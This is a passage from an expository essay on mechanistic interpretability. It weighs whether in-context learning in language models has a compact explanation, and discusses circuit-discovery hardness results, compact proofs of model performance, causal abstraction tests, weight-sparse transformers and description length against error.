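such functions, one for each way of filling in a table of 1,048,576 bits. As with the table of surnames, almost none of them has a description much shorter than the table itself. If training picked a function at random, the result would almost certainly be incompressible.

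But no practical network can compute most of the functions on its inputs. Qwen3-4B's weights take up 64 billion bits, so they can specify at most $2^{64\text{ billion}}$ functions. There are at least $10^{25}$ prompts of five tokens, so there are at least $2^{10^{25}}$ ways to answer them with yes or no. The network can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, and each one it can compute has a comparatively short description, namely the weights.

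Trained networks also generalise, which nothing could do with a random function, because the values one has seen reveal nothing about the others. Suppose that a short learning program sees the outputs for 10,000 of the 1,048,576 inputs and then predicts 99% of the rest correctly. To describe the function, we could list those 10,000 outputs and then correct the program's mistakes. A standard code needs about 0.081 bits per prediction for the corrections, so the total is

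$$10{,}000 + 1{,}038{,}576\times 0.081 \approx 94{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

plus the program itself. This is about 9% of the full table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same connection in general terms. They equate structure with compressibility and hold that a model generalises to the extent that it captures structure in its training data.

A network that generalises may still be impossible to compress. The 94,000 bits are few compared with the table of answers, but they are about the size of a network with 12,000 eight-bit weights. Such a network could predict unseen cases very well and still have no description shorter than its weights. The structure a network learns might also consist of a million small regularities, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect of Go. The counting argument therefore doesn't establish premise (3), but generalisation doesn't refute it either.

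### Running a system and explaining it

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its future state much faster than by letting it run through every step. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating each day in between, but an ecologist who wants to know which tree will fill a gap in a forest may have no such shortcut.

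*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to future AI systems that act in complicated environments. Its author argues that the most efficient way to predict such a system is to run it in that exact environment, and that studying its internal data provides no shortcut. Simplified models can still make reliable but limited predictions. The essay cites the Human Brain Project, which spent large sums on simulating a brain from the bottom up and, in the author's view, failed because brains are irreducible in this way.

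We can explain how a system works and still need to run it to find out what it will do. Rule 30, one of Wolfram's best-known examples, updates a row of black and white cells. If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour was black. If its left neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour were both white. There are eight possible combinations of three neighbouring cells, so eight bits specify the rule completely. Yet when the first row has a single black cell, nobody has found a much quicker way to get the middle cell of the millionth row than to compute the rows before it.

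| System | Description | Work needed for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe by three rules | short | little |
| Perfect Go by trying every continuation | short | far too much to finish |
| Middle cell of Rule 30's millionth row | short | apparently all the earlier rows |
| A table of a million random labels | long | one lookup |

Premise (3) concerns the middle column of the table, and computational irreducibility concerns the last column. The ecologists quoted in the essay also say that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even when they couldn't have predicted it.

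In-context learning is also a poor candidate for computational irreducibility. Qwen3-4B sends every prompt through 36 layers, whereas Rule 30 can run forever. Even if there were no shortcut through the layers, a description could state what each one does. Some small models do have a shortcut. For example, one can predict the output of Akyürek and colleagues' 16-layer transformer with the least-squares formula, without running any layers. Computational irreducibility may apply better to a model that writes a long text, because every token it produces becomes part of its next input.

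Readers of *The limited upside of interpretability* raised further objections in the comments. One pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, without running it, but someone who understood roughly how it works could predict that it will win. Another objected that some systems are easier to predict than others, and that labeling them reducible or irreducible hides this variation. The author accepted that rough predictions can be useful, but doubted that researchers could get them from a network's internals fast enough, or that they would hold in untested environments.

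### Hard to find does not mean absent

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding small circuits can be hard in networks made only of MLP layers. One problem they study is to find a set of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same answer as the full network on one given input when all other neurons are removed. This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly, but nobody knows an efficient method that finds one in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

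If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. The problem stays hard for shallower networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems, such as finding a circuit that gives the right answer on one input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would make the answer wrong. To find one, one can put the neurons in any order and keep only the first $k$. The answer is right with all the neurons and presumably wrong with none, so at some $k$, adding a single neuron must turn a wrong answer into a right one. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a $k$ among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The resulting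 circuit may contain many useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular search methods mostly find circuits of this weaker kind, which would explain why those circuits are often neither minimal nor faithful on new inputs.

A search can miss a short answer that is in plain sight. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The network combines the components by XOR (written $\oplus$), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

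| Component | Computes |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ each |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1\oplus x_2$ each |
| $v_6$ | $x_2\oplus x_2$, which is always 0 |

The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1\oplus x_2$, so the output is $x_2$. Although $v_1$ alone is enough to produce this output, a search that removes one component at a time can stop at $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, because removing any one of these three changes the output. A more thorough search, which also tries removing several components together, can still stop at a circuit twice as large as necessary, made up of $v_2$ and $v_4$, because $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$ and neither component is enough alone.

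Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves a similar result about a system's inputs. If every combination of input values can occur, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs that determines the system's decisions. But when the decisions come from a compact formula rather than a full table, even checking whether a single input can be left out is, in the worst case, as hard as the hardest problems of its kind. So finding the smallest set can be infeasible even when it is certain to exist.

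These proofs concern the worst case, including networks designed to hide a difficult puzzle. An ordinarily trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Known structure did help in one of Simas's examples, a digit classifier that received sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values, for about 4.3 billion combinations. The classifier was a decision tree, so comparing its branches was enough to establish which blocks it needed across all combinations. It needed fifteen, although eleven were enough for the 510 test images. The size of a faithful description can thus depend on the range of inputs it has to cover.

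A circuit is also only one kind of explanation. Barez and colleagues recall work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, as machines with a finite number of states. If such a network reports whether a string contains an even number of ones, a two-state machine describes what it does, no matter how many neurons take part or how hard it is to find the smallest set of neurons that suffices. The hardness results therefore give little support to premise (3). They give some support to premise (4), that better tools won't help, because they make it unlikely that any efficient tool can find the smallest circuit in every network.

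### Procedure and content

Lillicrap and Kording suggest dividing a description of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data. The principles include anatomy and the rules for how connections change, and the data are what a person has learned. For an artificial network, they treat the training code as compact and the weights as incompressible, which places everything about the trained network in the incompressible part.

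In-context learning complicates this division, because a trained network that learns from demonstrations contains a second learning procedure. If learning rules can be short while learned information is long, the procedure that uses the demonstrations might be short even if the model's knowledge isn't. Lillicrap and Kording don't discuss this case, so this is an inference from their view. A commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* makes a similar point. He argues that if an AI system had separate parts for planning and for modelling the world, researchers could learn a great deal from the planner without knowing how the system represents chairs.

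The two kinds of learning rule have different origins, which weakens the inference. People wrote the training code and preferred code they could understand. For brains, Lillicrap and Kording point out that DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, which limits how complicated the innate rules can be. Nothing comparable limits the procedure inside a language model. Gradient descent found that procedure and could have used any part of Qwen3-4B's 64 billion bits of weights. A short procedure is therefore possible but not guaranteed, and only experiments can show whether one exists separately from the knowledge it uses.

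Gao and Gao's parity experiment comes closest to a direct test. When the experimenters supplied the classes by hand, the lookup procedure could use, though far from perfectly, a distinction that the model had failed to extract. Induction heads are another good case, because they copy random tokens whose order the model can't have memorised.

In other cases, the procedure is less cleanly separated from its content. Gao and Gao's circuit needs extra heads for word labels, and the Pythia models do worse on rare tokens. Neither would happen if the procedure did not depend on its content.

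In the Markov-chain models, whether the algorithm can be separated from stored information about the chains depends on which circuit the model has learned. Counting transitions needs no stored chains. Recall by transitions also has a short formula, but the layers that compute it hold the information about the chains, and no experiment has removed the computation or the information and left the other working.

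For the foo/bar task, the lookup is reasonably separate from the knowledge it draws on. We can describe how the lookup uses a sentence's pleasantness without explaining how the earlier layers detect it. The unexplained part may be large, since Gao and Gao traced part of the early layers' contribution to about 600 tiny effects that they couldn't name, and recognising pleasant sentences may depend on as many arbitrary facts as recognising balloons does. Premise (3) could therefore be true of how the model interprets the query without being true of how it uses the demonstrations.

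### The opposite conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of a system that has learned explanations of the world, as long as those explanations don't exceed a certain complexity. In its weak form, people can understand most of it. They may use as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define the complexity limit exactly and to prove or refute the principle.

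Explanatory Optimism and premise (3) could both be true, since people with enough time might understand a description that can't be shortened. But Explanatory Optimism gives interpretability researchers a reason to keep looking for explanations, while the opacity argument gives them a reason to stop.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their idea to universality in computing. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough memory, and perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can likewise understand any other. The analogy supports less than it seems to, because simulating a system doesn't require understanding it. Someone with enough time could do every multiplication in Qwen3-4B by hand and get the right label for the foo/bar prompt without understanding any better why it was right.

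Actual explanations are better evidence that compact algorithms exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite networks in which researchers found genuine algorithms, while granting that other networks may have memorised answers or rely on collections of faulty shortcuts. Researchers have also explained induction heads and the circuits for Markov chains. Each of these successes shows that some networks contain compact algorithms. But researchers usually choose a behaviour because they expect to be able to explain it, so these successes are weak evidence of how often an arbitrarily chosen behaviour would have a compact explanation.

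The wording of the principle also makes it hard to refute, because someone could always dismiss whatever remains unexplained as unimportant. The early-layer effects that Gao and Gao couldn't name look negligible individually, but removing them all together lowers the margin by more than a quarter of the intact model's margin when the labels are "foo" and "bar".

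## How a compressed explanation is tested

Fixing the permitted error $\varepsilon$ in advance prevents anyone from dismissing an unexplained remainder as unimportant. The quantity $L_\varepsilon(M)$, from the definition of irreducibility, is the length of the shortest explanation with error at most $\varepsilon$. The curve of $L_\varepsilon(M)$ against $\varepsilon$ can only fall or stay level, because an explanation that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one.

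### Length against error

Take the table of a million surnames labelled by coin tosses, and let the error be the share of labels that a description gets wrong. Information theory gives the shortest possible length per label, on average, as

$$1-H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

Compare it with a second table of the same size, in which a rule of 1,000 bits gives the right label for 99% of the names and the other 1% are random exceptions:

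| Share of wrong labels allowed | Coin-toss table, in bits | Rule with exceptions, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | about 82,000 |
| 0.5% | 955,000 | about 36,000 |
| 1% | 919,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 531,000 | at most 1,000 |

No short description approximates the coin-toss table well. Even one half as long as the table gets more than 10% of the labels wrong. The second table's description becomes about eighty times shorter if 1% of the labels may be wrong. An irreducible network would have a curve like the coin-toss table's, with the description staying nearly as long as the weights until the error is so large that it explains very little. If in-context learning is distributed but compressible, the description should become much shorter once a small error is allowed.

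Researchers can't draw this curve for a real network. Each explanation they find gives one point, and the true curve passes through or below it. A low point can therefore refute irreducibility, but high points can't establish it because the true curve may be much lower.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes making this trade-off the official goal of interpretability. It starts from the minimum description length principle, which scores an explanation by its own length plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the original. It then limits the error and looks for the shortest explanation within that limit. The limit applies to every part of the explanation as well as to the final output, so the posterior predictive would not pass just by giving the right answers.

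The paper's worked example is a toy classifier with 64 inputs that names an animal and its colour. Describing it as one matrix takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three connected parts reduces this to 1,824 bits, and removing a connection that the colour part didn't need reduces it to 1,744, a reduction of 17% in total. The rest of the paper is theory and includes no language model. The proposal separately measures how hard the parts are for a person to interpret, since a shorter description may consist of stranger parts.

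### Explanations that shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured a trade-off of this kind on trained transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wanted to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some number. Running the model on every possible input would prove this, but it takes a very long time. A correct explanation of the model should allow a shorter proof, so they judged an explanation by how much computation it saved.

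Gross and colleagues studied models with one attention head and no MLP that take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. With the input 40, 40, 41, 40, the 41 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 40s share the rest, so the largest number has the most influence even in this awkward case.

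They wrote 102 kinds of proof and applied them to 151 models that differed only in their random seed. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about the model's workings | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | attention and copying are separate steps | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also how attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

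The cubic proof relies on the fact that if one of these one-layer models is right on all the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The sub-cubic proof saves more work by treating parts of the model separately and assuming the worst about how they combine. Better understanding of the model can also improve the guarantee without lengthening the proof. Without a step that uses how little some parts vary with one of their inputs, the last guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

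A proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt the model most, whereas an ordinary ablation replaces it with an average. Gross and colleagues identify this worst-case assumption as the main obstacle to compact proofs. When they approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combination of the errors was large enough to make the guarantee worthless.

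In-context learning would run into the same problem. If each of the roughly 600 tiny effects in Qwen3-4B's early layers is 0.003 nats and their signs are random, together they typically move the margin by about 0.07 nats. A proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 1.8 nats, more than three times the model's margin with "foo" and "bar". So the lack of a compact proof would be only weak evidence that a mechanism has no short description.

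The length of a proof also differs from the length of a description. The proofs for the largest-number task still use the model's weights. The model has 8,320 weights, by a count from its published dimensions, and the sub-cubic proof still needs about 8,000 numbers that are taken from the model instead of predicted by the explanation. That is far fewer than the roughly one billion numbers in a full table of the model's outputs, but only slightly fewer than the number of weights. "Attend to large numbers and copy them" is a much shorter description and is nearly always right about the answer, but guaranteeing its accuracy requires the weights.

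### Hundreds of neurons and one integral

The models that find the largest number have no MLPs. MLPs are harder to compress because they are nonlinear. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to a transformer with 512 neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59, meaning that counting returns to 0 after 58. The model represents each number by a few waves. Averaging the waves of the two inputs leaves them at half the frequency needed for the answer, so the MLP has to double it. Earlier researchers had confirmed this doubling by running the MLP on every input, but they had not explained how the MLP does it.

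Yip and colleagues found that the neurons carry out numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and for each frequency $k$ the neurons' sum approximates

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. The variable $\phi$ is the position of a neuron's rectangle along the curve.

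The computation in this trained network is distributed but still has a short description. Hundreds of neurons each add a thin rectangle to the approximation of an integral, so losing one should change the total very little. The description can state the integral once and give each neuron's frequency, position and width, instead of listing each neuron's connections to 59 inputs and 59 answers.

In the most closely studied model, the sum differs from the integral by only 3 to 5%. The guaranteed limit on the error, calculated without trying every input, was much looser, at 48 to 70%. That still counts as a success because a useless explanation would guarantee no limit below 100%. The explanation fit some models better than others. In 100 of 151 models, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the integral requires, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. The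 explanation also left out a smaller wave, at twice the main frequency, that appears in most neurons and helps the model where the integral alone gives a weak signal.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the largest-number models, doubts that proofs will ever scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* recommends assuming that unexplained parts have no special structure until someone points it out, just as people treat the digits of π as random. Such an explanation may turn out to be wrong, but small errors don't invalidate it as they would a proof.

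ARC scores such explanations in bits, adding the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains afterwards. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the TRUE outputs on all 256 possible inputs amount to 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit for the explanation but reduces the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other brings the total to 23 bits, all of it in the explanation, because "something or its opposite" is always true. In the irreducible case, no explanation would score better than a lookup table, and ARC would accept the lookup table.

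### Interventions on the algorithm and on the network

A short description can predict a network's answers and still be wrong about the mechanism that produces them. Causal abstraction, the most common formal test of the mechanism, requires that changing a variable in the proposed algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

A simple algorithm for the foo/bar prompt first sets a variable to the class of the query, then outputs the label that the demonstrations pair with that class. For an unpleasant query it outputs "bar", but if we overwrite the variable with "pleasant", it outputs "foo". To test whether the network works the same way, we run it on a pleasant query, copy the part of its activation that supposedly holds the class into a run on an unpleasant query, and check whether "foo" becomes more probable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share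 of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

The variable may not sit in particular entries of the vector, so researchers first transform the vector with an invertible mapping $\phi$. They swap some coordinates of the result and transform it back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h),\,\phi(h^*))\big)$$

where $h$ comes from the run they are altering and $h^*$ from the other run. Usually $\phi$ is a rotation, which means that the variable corresponds to a set of directions. A computer finds the rotation by trying to make the swaps succeed.

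Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that a layer's activations still identify the whole input and that each possible output can be produced by some activation at that layer. The mapping can then identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the mapping itself computes the answer, the test no longer depends on how the network solves the task.

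This happened in practice too. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained Pythia models, whose weights were random. The two smallest models can't do this task even when fully trained, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately.

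Restricting $\phi$ to linear mappings makes the test much more informative. In the largest Pythia model tested, which learns the task around training step 3,000, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the restriction isn't a complete safeguard. Testing on new material also helps. The flexible mapping failed when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in the data used to fit it.

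Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. Description length at least gives a way to measure that complexity. The mapping is part of the explanation, so its length should count. A single direction in a residual stream with 4,096 entries takes 4,096 numbers to specify, while a mapping that recognises whole prompts may need as much space as the network. The trivial explanation looks short only when the mapping is left out, though counting the mapping doesn't settle how to weigh length against accuracy.

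It is unclear how much a linear restriction might miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable nonlinearly, though some linear features need more than one dimension. Small networks do have nonlinear representations. In Akyürek and colleagues' regression transformers, which learn in context, only nonlinear probes could decode the intermediate quantities of least squares well. A strictly linear test might therefore reject a least-squares algorithm even if the model uses it.

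### Many explanations that pass

Several explanations that contradict each other can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every circuit, and they found 85 that reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit's neurons can be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network so that every intervention had matching effects in the algorithm and the network.

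Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. The number of explanations also grew with the network's size, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell as the network had to compute more functions at once, up to about four, presumably because computing more functions leaves less room for alternatives. Language models perform far more tasks than these toy networks, so the results may overstate how many explanations would fit a language model, but nobody can enumerate those explanations to check.

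If a thousand short explanations pass, the network can be compressed, which counts against irreducibility. But with so many passing, a pass is weak evidence that any one of them describes what the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for the parts of the network they leave out, which most circuits don't. Testing on more varied inputs should also help, since XOR has only four input combinations on which rival explanations could disagree.

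### Models trained to be sparse

Researchers can train a network to be easier to describe instead of compressing a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to stay at zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the model separately for each of several simple tasks. The resulting circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those from dense models that predict text equally well. At a given size, however, sparser models predict text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

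Jacob Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026) criticizes the pruning step. There is no reason for a model to contain a mechanism for a nonsense task, so when pruning succeeds on one, it must have assembled the mechanism from parts that do something else. The perfect match with untrained Pythia models is the same kind of failure. Testing only task performance would also never reveal that pruning had changed what a part does.

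A faithful circuit in a sparse model would not by itself show how a dense model works. Gauderis and colleagues classify weight-sparse training as direct analysis of a new model rather than interpretation of an existing one. Researchers can use a sparse model to show that a short solution exists and that training can find it. Such a model, like Gao and Gao's hand-built transformer, is a counterexample to the claim that the task itself requires an enormous mechanism. A dense model might have learned the same solution in scrambled form, or a different one. To find out, researchers would have to use the sparse circuit to predict the effects of interventions on the dense model. The OpenAI paper includes a preliminary attempt to connect sparse circuits to dense models.

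### Tests of in-context learning

The largest-number and modular-addition models each perform one fixed task, so the compact proofs in these two papers don't cover in-context learning. The Markov-chain transformers would be a good next case because they are small, they learn in context, and Gibson and colleagues have already described their circuits.

Tests in the spirit of causal abstraction have gone further by changing a model's internal activations. When Yang, Campbell and colleagues patched word roles and Gibson and colleagues patched task vectors, the predictions changed as they should if the proposed algorithms were right. These experiments copied the outputs of chosen components and did not train a flexible mapping, so Sutter and colleagues' objection barely applies to them. Controls with random weights have also helped, for example by weakening the early evidence that demonstrations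 act like fine-tuning.

Measurements of length against error are scarcer. Gao and Gao's sets of 79 and 189 heads give two points for Qwen3-4B, but the larger set has the larger error with "foo" and "bar", so the two points can't both lie on the curve of best explanations. More importantly, the heads they kept still ran with all their original weights, and so did the MLPs, so the test evaluated a computation with a long description even though the list of 79 heads is short. A stricter test would replace the reader heads with the softmax law, which has two fitted numbers per head, and a compact rule for matching classes and copying labels. If the model still gave nearly the same margins on new prompts and under new ablations, that part of the circuit would have a short description that had itself been tested.
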